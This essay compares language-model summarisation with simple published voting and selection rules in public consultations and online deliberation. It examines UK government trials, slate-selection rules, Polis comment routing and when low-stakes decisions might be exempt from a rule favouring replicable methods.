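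These gaps depend on the scoring model, whose scores correlated with people's ratings at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the next-best automated judge. If the scoring model recognises unusual opinions poorly, it could produce a gap even when a summary is fair. The comparison also included no summaries written by people and no slates chosen by a voting rule. The results give a county good reason to check a language model's summary for missing views, but they don't show that minorities would do better without a language model.

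### Trials in the British government

British officials have tried language models on real consultations, where they need to know which themes came up and how often. One such tool is Consult, built by the Incubator for AI, a team inside the government. According to DSIT's *Consult*, the official record of the tool, Consult first judges whether each response agrees with the proposal. It then generates themes, merges duplicates and rewords the themes neutrally. Officials can edit the list before the tool assigns themes to responses.

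The savings can be large. Think Digital Partners' *Government built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (2025) reports that Consult grouped more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

To measure accuracy, evaluators compare the themes that the tool assigns to a response with those that a person assigns. They use a score called F1:

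F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is the share of the tool's themes that the person also assigned, and R is the share of the person's themes that the tool also assigned. If the person assigned themes A and C and the tool assigned only A, P is 1, R is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.

Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) ran Consult's first live trial, on a Scottish Government consultation about cosmetic procedures, and reported it in *Consult Evaluation*. The Incubator for AI's later report, *Consult Evaluation* (2025), shares its main title but covers a consultation on disability benefits, for which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) tests a separate tool.

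| Trial | F1, tool against person | F1, person against person | Reviewers saw the tool's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult, cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | Not measured | Yes |
| Consult, disability benefits | 0.816 | 0.710 | Yes |
| CAT, blind test | 0.75 | Not reported as F1 | No |
| CAT, live pilots | 0.93 | Not reported as F1 | Yes |

In the benefits trial, the tool's themes matched the reviewers' themes more closely than the reviewers' themes matched each other. But the reviewers all started from the tool's themes and edited them, which can produce this pattern by itself. Suppose the tool assigns theme A to a response. One reviewer keeps A and adds B, while another keeps A and adds C. The agreement score is 0.67 between the tool and each reviewer, but 0.5 between the two reviewers.

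Reviewers took a median of 19 seconds per response, and many of the responses were short. They added almost three times as many themes as they removed, which suggests that the tool tended to leave themes out. The tool did less well at first on responses from an organised campaign. It scored 0.46 and 0.42 against two reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In a second round, with one reviewer per response, the score rose to 0.86. An increase that large may reflect how the reviewers worked as much as how well the tool did.

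The blind test of CAT is better evidence, because the analysts and the tool worked without seeing each other's answers. CAT scored 0.75, well below its 0.93 when reviewers could see its output. The two tests used different questions, so seeing the output may not explain the whole difference. The department could also compare people with each other in some cases, using other measures of agreement. In those cases, CAT generally agreed with a person at least as well as another person did. This supports using CAT to assign themes from a list that people have drawn up.

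CAT was less reliable at drawing up the list of themes. Without help, it found about 75% of the themes that people found, and it can't assign a theme that isn't on its list. In an earlier experiment that the department cites, F1 never rose above 0.45 when a language model had to both find and assign the themes. The department therefore has officials read a random sample of responses and correct the list. It treats a formal check of individual assignments as optional, although Think Digital Partners' *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload* (2026) reports the department as saying that people review all AI outputs. The department estimates that CAT saves 50–70% of the cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation.

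The OECD's *AI Consultation Summary* (2026) describes a government consultation on rules for high-risk AI in which staff used AI to help with summaries but still read and checked every response. This protects against missed views but gives up much of the saving that makes such tools attractive.

The British trials provide less evidence about small minorities than about common themes. The benefits evaluators compared the order of themes before and after people's corrections to see whether the tool's errors would change the overall message. Themes moved by half a place on average. But the evaluators left out any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses, because small changes in the count could shift its rank a long way. With 5,000 responses, a concern that 240 people raised would be excluded.

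Reviewers also marked 4.5% of responses as making a substantive point that no listed theme covered. That is about 3,200 of the 70,738 responses in the main round. The evaluators reasonably conclude that the list had no common gaps, but those responses could still include rare concerns. They checked one group directly and found that Consult performed about equally well for people with and without a disability. CAT looks for rare themes separately, and the transport department found no systematic difference in CAT's accuracy between demographic groups.

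### When capability brings people in

A more capable method can also increase input legitimacy by letting more people take part. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) observe in *Position* that public meetings favour people with time, confidence and skill at speaking, and tend to exclude shift workers and non-native speakers. Language models can translate contributions, simplify technical language and help people express a view, and some residents could not take part without this help.

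Imagine that Warren County doesn't translate the ideas residents post, most of which are in English. A resident who reads only Spanish can't vote on those, and few of her neighbours will approve of an idea she posts in Spanish because few can read it. A selection rule designed to protect minorities can only protect support that the votes record. The county could publish every vote so that anyone could repeat the computation, but her idea would be missing each time, and she would have little reason to accept the result as fair.

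However, people can have their words included and still have no influence. Weinberg imagines a state that receives 15,000 responses about healthcare in English, Spanish and Mandarin. Many Spanish speakers write about access to care for undocumented residents, but the summary files their concern under "access and affordability", so officials never learn what they said. Weinberg warns that summaries of multilingual debates often adopt the framing of people who speak the majority language.

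A similar problem could arise in the Habermas Machine. Its developers note that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. If so, the simulated election would give everyone one vote but record some people's votes wrongly. The published voting rule would look fair, and a recount of the predicted rankings would not reveal the error.

Short slates and opinion maps can also misrepresent a minority, but a slate keeps participants' own words, and everyone can see that it is short. A fluent summary may look complete even when it has merged a specific complaint into a general heading.

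The trade-off between wider participation and a result that people can check depends on what deep learning is used for. If it is used for translation, an organiser can publish each original beside its translation, so any bilingual resident can compare them sentence by sentence. The county gains participants with little loss of openness, although some people wary of AI may stay away.

Summaries are harder to check because they can't be compared with a single passage. Weinberg suggests showing participants how the software categorised their contributions and letting them report mistakes. This would catch the misfiled Spanish responses if the people who wrote them checked, but judging whether the summary gave those responses enough weight requires comparing it with the whole debate.

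Weinberg would also bar any tool from public deliberation unless independent tests show that it protects dissenting and rare contributions about as well as people do. None of the evaluations above measures this. To test it, an organiser could have people and software summarise the same responses independently, then count how many rare concerns each kept. The organiser could also include a slate chosen by a voting rule, to see whether this simpler method protects a minority or leaves it out.

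## What it means to deliver a function approximately

Grossi's rule favours a simple algorithm only if it delivers at least approximately the same function as deep learning. He doesn't say how close the approximation must be or how to measure it. A county that wants to apply the rule must first define the function, then settle both points.

### Describing the job

In the invented debate about night buses, bike lanes and a riverfront park, a voting rule can choose a representative set of comments for the platform to show. If the platform has to write a statement of common ground instead, a voting rule can at best pick a comment that people on all sides approve of. That works if a resident has already written a good compromise, such as paying for night buses out of parking fees. If nobody has, no selection rule can produce one, because it can only return what people wrote. A language model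 could put the compromise together from comments that each contain part of it.

Smaller differences in wording matter too. In *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, the platform highlights comments according to a score, which might measure engagement or the quality of the conversation. A platform that wants to highlight "comments people respond to" can simply count replies. If it wants to highlight "comments that improve the debate", there may be no simple solution, because judging whether a comment is respectful or well argued means processing its words.

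Grossi defines the slate problem as using a partly filled attitude matrix to find a few ideas that fairly represent everyone. This definition suits simple algorithms, which work on votes. He puts representations that depend on the text of the ideas in a separate class, "rich representations", which ranges from word clouds to generated group statements. A word cloud prints frequent words in larger type, and anyone can repeat the count. In Warren County, one might have shown that residents often wrote about housing, but not whether they wanted more of it. Whether that approximates a summary depends on how much officials needed to know beyond the topic.

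Defining the function as "a digest by topic" rules out every voting rule in advance, while an opponent of Gemini could define it as anything that informs officials, which a list of five comments would satisfy. A fairer definition would start from what readers have to do with the result. Warren County's volunteers had to write recommendations, so they needed to know which concerns residents had raised, including rare ones. The county could give some volunteers a digest and others a set of selected comments, then ask each group which concerns it had learned about. To keep the test fair, the county should publish the definition and the test before anyone sees what either method produces.

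### Two published rules, two slates

Simple algorithms can produce different results even on a task that all of them can do. Suppose ten people take part in a debate and the slate has room for two ideas. Seven people approve of ideas a and b, and the other three approve only of c. Harmonic scoring gives each participant a full point for the first idea on the slate that they approve of and half a point for the second, while coverage gives one point whether they approve of one or both.

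| Slate | Harmonic score | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 7 × 1.5 = 10.5 | 7 |
| a and c | 7 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 10 | 10 |

Harmonic scoring selects a and b, while coverage selects a and c. Under harmonic scoring, a second idea for the seven adds 7 × 1/2 = 3.5 points, while a first idea for the three adds 3. If the split were six to four, a and b would score 9 and a and c would score 10, so c would get a place. In general, a minority facing one united majority needs more than a third of the participants to win one of two places under harmonic scoring.

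Someone who thinks the three deserve a place may prefer coverage. But if nine people approved of a and b and one person approved only of c, maximizing coverage would still select a and c, because that pair includes something approved by all ten people, while a and b would satisfy only nine. One participant with an eccentric idea would then fill half the slate. A proportional rule would guarantee a united group one of the two places only if it made up at least half the participants, so three in ten could not count on one.

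Both rules can be stated in one sentence, but they set different thresholds for how large a minority must be before the public summary has to include it. Replacing a language model with a published rule makes this judgement easier to dispute, but someone still has to make it.

The same disagreement appears in real data. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* compares rules on six questions about protests, each answered by between 105 and 307 Americans on Remesh. It focuses on two controversial questions, where five randomly chosen opinions would leave more than 20% of participants without one they approved of. Choosing the opinions with the most approvals did no better than a random draw on this measure, and sometimes did worse. A "bridging" rule, which looks for opinions that every political group accepts, was best at finding agreement but left more people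 unrepresented than the proportional rules. It also requires each participant's political leaning, which many platforms don't collect and some participants would refuse to give.

The researchers' own rule assigns roughly equal numbers of participants to each selected opinion and tries to avoid near-duplicates. It usually represented the most people when the slate had two or three opinions. On somewhat longer slates, a rule that spreads its choices across the range of opinion could beat other proportional rules. No rule was best on every measure. The researchers also asked ChatGPT to choose, but they left it out of the main comparison because it occasionally returned fewer opinions than requested.

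These simple rules depended on a more complex model. Each participant had voted on only a few opinions, and Remesh had used the model, which draws on language-model data, to estimate the remaining votes. The researchers converted the estimated probabilities into approvals and disapprovals before applying the rules. They found similar patterns in a British dataset with no missing votes, so the estimated votes probably don't explain their results. But if a county published only the selection rule, outsiders couldn't repeat the step that produced most of the votes.

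### The quality gap

Once an organiser has chosen a measure, the quality gap between two methods is the difference between their scores on it:

gap = Q(deep learning) − Q(simple algorithm)

Here Q is a score for which higher is better, and both methods work on the same debate. A positive gap is the capability an organiser gives up by choosing the simple algorithm, while a negative gap means the simple algorithm performs better.

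The sign of the gap can depend on the measure. Suppose that in the debate among ten people a language model picks a and c, and the published rule picks a and b. The gap is 3 under coverage, so the county loses something by using the rule, but −0.5 under harmonic scoring, so the county gains. Saying that a method performs "nearly as well" therefore means little without naming the measure.

The gap also depends on which simple algorithm the organiser tries. Venkat (2024), in *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*, reports a randomised controlled trial, using a nationally representative sample, of three ways to reduce a debate to a small set of comments. The first was Polis's existing analysis, which is based on its opinion groups. The second drew on voting theory and was designed to represent all perspectives. The third drew on abstract argumentation,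 a branch of logic that studies which arguments conflict, and was designed to keep comments within a perspective from contradicting each other.

Venkat judged the selection methods by how well participants felt the summaries represented their concerns. The method based on voting theory consistently did better than Polis's current analysis, although Venkat thinks it needs more theoretical work before it fully suits real use. This evidence is useful because participants judged the summaries against their own concerns, whereas most comparisons use a formula. However, participants can't easily tell whether a summary is fair to everyone else. The trial compared selection methods only with each other, so we can't tell from it how they would fare against a language model's digest. But the result does suggest that a county that compared Gemini only with Polis's existing analysis could overstate what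 it would lose by avoiding deep learning.

### Close to the best possible, or close to the rival

Computer scientists often call an algorithm "approximate" when its result is provably close to the best possible one, which is a different sense from the one Grossi's rule requires. Finding the best slate can take far too long when there are many ideas, because the number of possible slates grows so quickly. There are about 75 million ways to fill five places from 100 ideas. Faster methods are not guaranteed to find the best slate.

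A common shortcut for coverage is the greedy method, which repeatedly adds the idea that reaches the most people not yet represented. Suppose twelve people take part. Participants 1 to 6 support idea d, and participants 7 to 12 support idea e. Idea f has eight supporters, four from each half. With two places to fill, the greedy method takes f first because it has the most supporters. Adding d or e then brings in only two more people, for a total of ten. The best slate is d and e, which covers all twelve.

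Mathematicians have proved that the greedy method always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage, where e is the mathematical constant 2.718…. The proof holds for any set of votes, including votes nobody has cast yet, which an experiment can't establish. It also means that any other method choosing from the same ideas, including a language model, could cover at most about 1.6 times as many people.

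The guarantee doesn't establish how the greedy method compares with an actual language model, which might choose a much worse slate. It also applies only to the score in the proof, so a slate with perfect coverage could still consist of two vague comments that everyone likes but officials can't use. To apply Grossi's rule, a county has to run a trial comparing the two methods on the function it needs.

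### Questions for expert panels

*Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) reports one such trial. It used records of deliberative polls, in which a sample of the public discusses an issue in small groups and then puts questions to experts, who have time for only a few. In each of 12 sessions on American electoral reform and on AI, participants had proposed between 48 and 293 questions for a slate of 7 to 11 to put to the experts.

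The researchers compared the questions moderators had chosen with several alternatives. An integer program, a standard optimisation method, searched the participants' own questions for the most representative slate. GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024, read all the questions and wrote new ones that summarised them. The researchers ran it 100 times for each session and recorded the average and best results.

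They measured representation by looking for the largest group with a shared complaint. A group counts if all its members are closer to one omitted question than any of them is to the slate. If c is the size of the largest such group, n the number of participants and k the number of places, the score is

α = c × k / n

and lower is better. A score of 1 means that the group is exactly as large as one place's share of the participants. In the debate among ten people, the slate of a and b leaves out three people who all want c, so α is 3 × 2/10 = 0.6. The slate of a and c leaves nobody out and scores 0.

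| Method | Average α over 12 sessions | Largest group with a shared complaint in the session with 293 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.248 | about 34 people |
| Moderators | 1.097 | about 60 people |
| GPT-4o, average of 100 slates | 0.821 | about 28 people |
| GPT-4o, best of 100 slates | 0.441 | 15 people |
| Integer program | 0.366 | 7 people |

The program, the simpler method, scored better than GPT-4o's average slate in every session. Lower scores are better, and the program scored 0.366 against 0.821 for an average GPT-4o slate, a difference of −0.455. Against the best of 100 GPT-4o slates, the difference shrinks to −0.075, with the program ahead in six sessions, GPT-4o ahead in three and three ties. The moderators' slates were less representative than GPT-4o's average in ten sessions, although moderators may also have considered which questions the experts could answer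 well.

The comparison favours the program, because it searched for the slate with the lowest α, the measure used to judge both, whereas GPT-4o was only asked for representative questions. The researchers' other results allow a partial check. To estimate how close a participant was to a question, they compared it with the question that person had proposed, using an embedding model, a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They repeated this with three such models. When the program chose questions using one of them, a small model called MiniLM, and OpenAI's embedding model did the scoring, the program's average α rose from 0.366 to 0.454. That is still better than GPT-4o's average in all 12 sessions. The program's lead therefore doesn't come only from fitting one model's quirks, though the embedding models may share some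 errors.

The same results show that the program didn't always find the best slate. In one session, the slate it found using OpenAI's embedding model scored 0.525, while the slate it had chosen using MiniLM scored a better 0.393 on the same test. The program probably missed the better slate because it takes a shortcut, considering levels of similarity only in steps of 0.01. GPT-4o's best slate in that session also scored 0.393, so one of GPT-4o's three wins came from this shortcut, since participants' own questions could have done equally well. In the other two, new wording may have helped, because a question that combines several others can satisfy people whom no original question would.

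De and colleagues estimated every preference from the text, without asking the participants which questions they would have liked to hear. They tested the embedding models on pairs of questions from the website Quora that people had marked as duplicates or not. Given one pair of each type, the models would rate the duplicates as more similar about 87% of the time. Recognising duplicates is easier than inferring what a person wants to ask an expert. For example, someone who proposed a question about the cost of new voting machines might care more about fraud.

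The label "simple" is also only partly accurate, because the search is a fully stated procedure but the embedding model that supplies its input uses deep learning. An outsider could download one of the small open models and repeat the embedding step, but would struggle to explain why two questions received a similarity of 0.7. A county that wanted to avoid neural networks could instead ask participants to vote on some of the questions, which would take more of their time and leave gaps in the table.

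GPT-4o's questions, however, were usually better written and fitted together better as a set. One question the program chose for the first session began with the opinion that ranked-choice voting "seems like a good idea" before asking for two pros and two cons. GPT-4o could also produce a slate from hundreds of questions while people waited, whereas the program might take too long. GPT-4o is now an old model, so a current one might narrow the gap or reverse it. These results support the view that a county can avoid a language model without losing capability when the function is to choose a representative set of questions, but they support it much less when the function is to write clear questions within a minute.

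### Seventeen thousand simulated polls

Syed and colleagues tried to put a general limit on what deep learning could add. They study polls in which people read arguments for and against a proposal before voting, and there are too many arguments to read. Their published rule ranks each argument by

score = E + aS + bR

where E is the number of people who endorsed the argument, S is the total endorsements of the arguments it supports, and R is the total endorsements of those it rebuts. The weights a and b are settings that each voter can change. In one of their examples, a city is considering more night buses. The argument that existing vehicles could run the extra services has 12 endorsements, and it rebuts an objection that has 39. With b at 0.5, it scores 12 + 0.5 × 39 = 31.5. (The full rule can also give less weight to a link that few people have asserted, which makes manipulation harder.)

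They tested the rule in about 17,000 runs of a simulation. In the standard version, 1,000 artificial voters arrive one after another. Each sees a slate of up to 20 arguments on each side, votes, and sometimes writes a new argument. There are 30 possible reasons on each side, and coverage here means the share of those reasons that a voter's slate mentions.

For comparison, the researchers used a greedy method that reads the labels showing which reasons each argument contains, and always adds the argument with the most new ones. The published rule never looks at these labels. The summary of the paper puts the rule's shortfall against this ceiling at 0.035, but the detailed results give slightly lower figures:

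| Reasons counted | Published rule | Label-reading ceiling | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reasons present by the end of the poll | 0.806 | 0.837 | 0.031 |
| Reasons already present when each voter arrived | 0.968 | 1.000 | 0.032 |

The shortfall varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.014, so the discrepancy hardly matters, and "about three percentage points" fairly describes all three figures. The scores in the top row are lower because early voters couldn't see reasons that nobody had written yet, and no selection method could have changed that. The figures in the table come from ten runs on a single proposal with no attempt at manipulation. Nearly all of the 17,000 runs tested other things.

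Syed and colleagues infer that an opaque system could improve coverage by at most three points, so using a rule that people can check loses little coverage. They didn't test an opaque system because they wouldn't accept one anyway, so their inference depends entirely on the upper limit on coverage.

In these runs, no system could have covered more than the greedy method, which covered every reason that existed when each voter arrived. In general, though, a greedy method has only the 63% guarantee, so a cleverer system might find a better slate. The greedy method succeeded here partly because a slate of 20 arguments had ample room for 30 reasons. When the researchers cut the slate to five, the published rule covered only about 45% of reasons. Each argument contained between two and five reasons, so five well-chosen arguments could in principle have covered up to 25 of the 30. On a phone screen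 with room for five comments, the rule might fall short by far more than three points.

In a larger set of runs without manipulation, a slate drawn at random covered almost as large a share of the reasons (0.8181) as the published rule did (0.8205). If a three-point loss is small enough to justify using the rule, it is also small enough to justify not ranking the arguments at all. By the end of a poll there were only about 50 arguments on each side, so each slate showed around two-fifths of them, and nearly any choice would have covered most reasons. Warren County had 3,940 ideas, so a slate of the same size would have shown a far smaller share of them.

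To test manipulation, the researchers let a quarter of the voters flood the poll with arguments that all repeated the same two reasons. The published rule's coverage fell to 0.373, below the 0.444 of a random draw. The best possible slate must do at least as well as a random one, so the rule's shortfall was at least 0.07, more than twice the advertised figure. An organiser of a contested vote would care more about this result than about the one from a poll without manipulation.

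Syed and colleagues reply that coverage alone is a poor test of a ranking, since it ignores order and most people read only the first few items. Under the same flood, the first five arguments covered about 32% of reasons with their rule and 19% with a random draw. The rule also captured 76% of the endorsements that a slate of that size could have captured in a peaceful poll, compared with 49% for a random draw. This second advantage is close to automatic, because the rule ranks arguments mainly by endorsements. A measure that rewards popular arguments may also disadvantage minorities, and the researchers say they haven't examined whether it does.

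The rule's coverage improved relative to chance when many contributions gave no reasons. When 70% of new arguments gave none, the rule covered roughly 0.57 of the reasons, compared with 0.51 for a random draw. This improvement depends on the simulated voters, whose choices the rule builds on. They choose arguments worded like their own position, so they tend to pass over arguments without reasons. If real people endorsed slogans as readily as reasons, the advantage would disappear. The simulated voters also never change their minds, and Syed and colleagues accept that the size of the effects may not carry over to people.

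Even a perfect ceiling would apply only to methods that select existing arguments. A language model that writes a digest can fit 30 reasons into a paragraph and mention that one of them came up 400 times. The simulations therefore give a county some grounds for using a published rule to choose what voters read when the slate is long and nobody is flooding the debate. They provide little evidence of what the county would lose by giving up written summaries.

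### Whether people must give up accuracy to get an interpretable model

Outside work on public deliberation, researchers have argued for years about whether models that people can understand are less accurate. Many practitioners assume they are, and choose an opaque model when accuracy matters. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, dispute this assumption for at least some uses, and credit the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin with an earlier version of the argument. Rudin says designers make a model interpretable by restricting its form so that it is useful to someone or respects what is already known about the subject. Critics of the assumption hold that such restrictions often reduce accuracy little or not at all, and that there is then no reason to accept an opaque model.

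Grote and Buchholz set two conditions for a real trade-off. It must be impossible to have both benefits at once, and each option must be better than the other in some respect that matters. If one model is as accurate as another and easier to understand, the choice is easy. They argue that people can often reach this position by specifying exactly where and for what purpose they will use a model.

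If only representation counts, the expert panels fit this description, because the integer program beat an average GPT-4o slate on the researchers' measure and its steps are public. Organisers who also want polished wording and a quick answer still face the trade-off. For writing a statement of common ground, there may be no simple method to compare with deep learning. Recent evidence from deliberation therefore supports the critics of the trade-off when the task is choosing among contributions, but barely covers writing new text.

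This argument is hard to borrow because some of a platform's functions have no true answers. In machine learning, accuracy usually means how close a model's predictions come to the true answers on data it hasn't seen. If a platform hides Ana's vote on bike lanes and uses two methods to predict it, anyone can check the predictions against her actual vote. But a slate has no true answer to compare with. Whether a and b or a and c is the better choice depends on how much a minority of three in ten deserves, so Grote and Buchholz's solution of settling the matter on grounds of knowledge alone isn't available. Specifying the purpose more exactly would help a hospital choose software to detect tumours, but participants in a public debate may disagree about the purpose itself.

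Claims that a model is "interpretable" also need testing. Researchers tend to apply the word to whole families of models, such as short decision trees or formulas that add up a few weighted factors. But when people are asked to predict what a model will do, or to name the factor that mattered most, they don't always do better with these models than with opaque ones. More information about a model can even confuse them. An organiser who gives up some quality so that residents can follow a method should check that they can, for example by showing them a small table of votes and asking which comments the method would select.

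This dispute also doesn't settle how much quality an organiser must give up for replicability, because an open language model can be replicable and still opaque. The quality gap between Gemini and an open model is separate from the gap between Gemini and a voting rule, and an organiser who mainly wants outsiders to be able to repeat the work needs to measure both.

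## Stakes, frequency and the exception for minor decisions

Grossi exempts decisions whose legitimacy matters little, such as frequent ones with low stakes, but he doesn't define stakes or explain why frequency matters. The exception might cover almost nothing if read narrowly, but a broad reading would let a county use deep learning for most of what a platform does, since most of the platform's individual choices are tiny.

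### What makes the stakes high

The stakes of a decision depend on how large its effects are, how hard it is to reverse, and whether the result is binding.

In the invented debate about night buses, bike lanes and a riverfront park, ending the night buses would make no difference to most residents, but a hospital cleaner who works late might lose her job. This would not show in an average over all residents, so an organiser should also consider the people a decision affects most. The county could bring the buses back a year later, though the cleaner might not get her job back. If it sold the riverfront for housing, it could hardly make it a park afterwards.

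A consultation can have large effects even though officials can reject its findings, while a council has to carry out the result of a binding vote. For example, if Warren County's summary left out a concern, the volunteers who worked with it would have had to find that concern elsewhere. Whether a result is binding therefore shouldn't be the only test of stakes. Organisers usually ask only for advice, so that test would class nearly every consultation as low-stakes.

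When a result is only advisory, the organiser has to estimate how likely an error is to reach the final decision. If officials adopt nine in ten recommendations, calling them advisory changes little. An organiser can also lower the stakes by design, for example by recommending a six-month bus trial instead of a permanent service.

### Frequent decisions and minor ones

Grossi's example joins two properties that can occur separately:

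| | Rare | Frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Choosing the cover picture for the final report | Choosing the next idea a resident sees |
| High stakes | Writing the summary that volunteers work from | Deciding whether each submitted idea may appear |

A benefits office may decide thousands of claims a day, and each one can determine whether somebody can pay the rent. Frequency does make the work harder to do by hand. Nobody could have picked the next idea for Warren County's residents a million times. But this is a reason to use some kind of software, and a published rule can make a million choices as easily as a neural network can.

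Frequency also matters because even a small systematic error adds up over a long series of decisions, while random errors largely cancel out. Suppose a platform chooses a million times between two equally good ideas. If it picks at random, the two totals will usually differ by less than 2,000. If it picks one idea 51% of the time, that idea will appear about 20,000 more times than the other. For frequent decisions, the exception is therefore safest when errors don't consistently favor the same kind of outcome, which is harder to check if the method is opaque.

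### How Polis chooses the next statement

Routing, the choice of what each participant sees next, is the most obvious candidate for the exception. Polis does it with a short formula. *Comment Routing*, a page by the platform's developers, the Computational Democracy Project, explains that Polis favours comments that are new, help locate participants on the opinion map, or seem likely to foster consensus. Comments that many people pass on appear less often.

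Gelauff took the exact formula from the source code:

priority = [(1 − p) × (E + 1) × a × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

Here S is the number of responses to a statement, including passes. With A agreements and P passes, a is (A + 1)/(S + 2) and p is (P + 1)/(S + 2), so both are one half for a statement with no responses. E is the statement's distance from the centre of the opinion map, which is larger for statements that separate the groups. The last factor favours new statements, starting at 9 and falling to 3 after ten responses. The software then picks the next statement at random, with each statement's chance proportional to its priority.

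The formula gives these values for statements at the centre of the map, where E is 0:

| Responses so far | Priority |
|---|---|
| 10 agreements | 6.35 |
| None | 5.06 |
| 5 agreements and 5 disagreements | 1.89 |
| 10 disagreements | 0.053 |
| 10 passes | 0.0004 |

A statement with ten agreements is 121 times as likely to appear next as one with ten disagreements, if both are equally far from the centre. The two differ only in a, which is 11/12 for the first and 1/12 for the second, and squaring the ratio of 11 gives 121. The second statement would be equally likely to appear only if its E + 1 were 11 times as large. With 30 responses each instead of ten, the first statement would be 31², or 961, times as likely to appear.

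Passes count even more heavily against a statement. The developers take them as a sign that a comment is unclear, irrelevant or unfocused, but they mention an ongoing discussion about whether people also pass on expert comments because the language is technical. An engineer's warning about building on a flood plain could disappear from view this way.

Favouring agreement makes some sense if the aim is to find common ground, but it gives the first few voters a large influence, which is a particular risk for ideas that a minority supports. If 30% of participants support an idea, there is about a 17% chance that the first five voters all disagree with it, compared with about 0.2% for an idea with 70% support. After five such votes, the idea's priority falls to 0.37, and a statement nobody has seen is 13 times as likely to appear next.

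The idea can recover because its priority never reaches zero. The Computational Democracy Project's *Semi Randomly* says that any accepted comment might appear to any participant at any time. It gives the reason as ensuring "an even spread of votes", but a ratio of 121 to one seems far from even.

Routing matters more when a conversation has more statements. Gelauff estimates that the median participant responded to 93% of the statements in conversations with few of them, so routing mainly determined their order. In open-ended conversations, the median participant responded to 15%. In Warren County, the average resident answered about one idea in 30, so routing largely determined which ideas residents never saw.

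Gelauff's data give some reason to doubt that the formula buries many unpopular statements. If it did, statements with many votes should be much more popular than statements in general. Yet the share of statements that drew more agreement than disagreement was only slightly higher among those with at least 50 votes (83.6%) than among those with at least one vote from someone other than the author (80.2%). These figures combine long and short conversations, so they could hide a larger effect in long ones.

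They may also combine different kinds of routing. Between March 2025 and July 2026, a bug made Polis give statements roughly equal priority, regardless of how people voted on them. Until January 2018, Polis had also given statements equal priority by design. Warren County's conversation ran in February and March 2025, so its routing may have changed partway through, depending on when its server received the faulty code.

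Gelauff could see the bug because the code is open. If a company had run the same router secretly, outsiders could have detected the change only from records of what each participant saw, and Polis's exports don't contain those. This is a reason to prefer open, simple methods even for choices that look trivial. But the bug lasted about 16 months in code that anyone could read, so an organiser who relies on open code should also have someone test what the software does.

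Gelauff suggests using the bug as a natural experiment. In his data, 84.2% of participants' statements won majority agreement, compared with 70.1% of the statements organisers wrote before the conversation opened. If the formula helped to cause this gap by favouring agreement, the gap should differ in conversations that ran with equal priorities.

### One choice or the whole series

Each routing choice, judged on its own, clearly falls under Grossi's exception. If the software shows Ana the bike lanes before the park, she loses nothing worth complaining about. But over a whole conversation, these choices help determine which ideas get enough votes to be noticed.

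The organiser has good reason to judge the whole series, because Grossi's rule is about choosing an algorithm. A county chooses its router once, and the software then applies that choice a million times. Grossi compares these algorithms to a parliament's rules of order, which are important even though the chair applies them hundreds of times a day.

A fixed preference can also affect some groups more than others. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* warns that ranking comments by diverse approval, meaning approval from people in different groups, could make politically moderate comments more visible while leaving people with other views unrepresented. Each comment's placement would be easy to defend, but someone with unusual views might rarely find a comment they agreed with.

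The exception can still cover some small choices even if each is judged as part of a series. A platform might choose thousands of times between two almost identical comments about night buses, and it would make little difference if it always showed the same one. The order of the statements also matters less in a short conversation where everybody answers everything. The exception should apply unless a bias that the method might plausibly have, repeated every time, could change which ideas reach the final report.

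An organiser can check this during the conversation by giving a random tenth of participants equal routing and comparing the results. In Warren County, that would have been about 789 people, who at the average voting rate would have supplied around 26 votes per idea. That would have been enough to reveal a popular idea that the main router had buried, but too few to measure small differences. The test would also work for an opaque router, because it doesn't require anyone to understand the method.

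### Errors that silence one person

Errors in translation and spam filtering may hardly change the overall picture of the debate, but a single error can matter a great deal to one person.

Suppose a resident writes in Spanish that she is not opposed to the riverfront park, and the translation software drops the "not". Everyone who reads only English then votes on an opinion she doesn't hold. Among 10,000 comments, this error has almost no effect on the overall result, but it reverses her contribution. She may not notice, because she reads her comment in Spanish.

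Translation needs the exception only if a simpler method can do it at least roughly, but the stakes still determine what safeguards the organiser needs. Publishing the original texts makes most translation errors reversible, but only if someone who reads both languages compares the versions before voting ends.

Spam filtering is a harder case for the rule because simple alternatives exist. A platform could block comments that contain links, or limit each account to five ideas an hour. Anyone could check these rules, and users could see why the platform blocked their comments. A neural network would probably catch more spam, but users would find it harder to learn why it blocked their comments.

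The stakes can be high even when the overall error rate is low. If a filter wrongly removed 1% of 3,940 genuine ideas, about 39 residents would lose an idea. The errors might also affect some groups more than others. Suppose 3,500 of the ideas come from fluent English speakers and 440 from people still learning English. If the filter wrongly removes 0.5% of the first group's ideas and 5% of the second's, the overall rate is still 1%, but a learner's idea is ten times as likely to be removed.

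A wrongful removal can be corrected only if the author finds out about it, and Polis doesn't notify authors. If a platform notified authors and let them appeal to a person, most wrongful removals would be temporary, which would lower the stakes whatever kind of filter the platform used.

An organiser using the exception therefore needs to consider both the worst effect a single error could have on one person and the combined effect of all the choices. Routing may have a large combined effect even if each error does little harm. A spam filter whose errors fall evenly may have little combined effect but still seriously affect one person. The organiser can rely on Grossi's wording more safely when both effects are small.

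### What people prefer as the stakes rise

The exception assumes that legitimacy matters more when the stakes are high. Studies of public attitudes support this, but they also suggest that people care more about accuracy in those cases.

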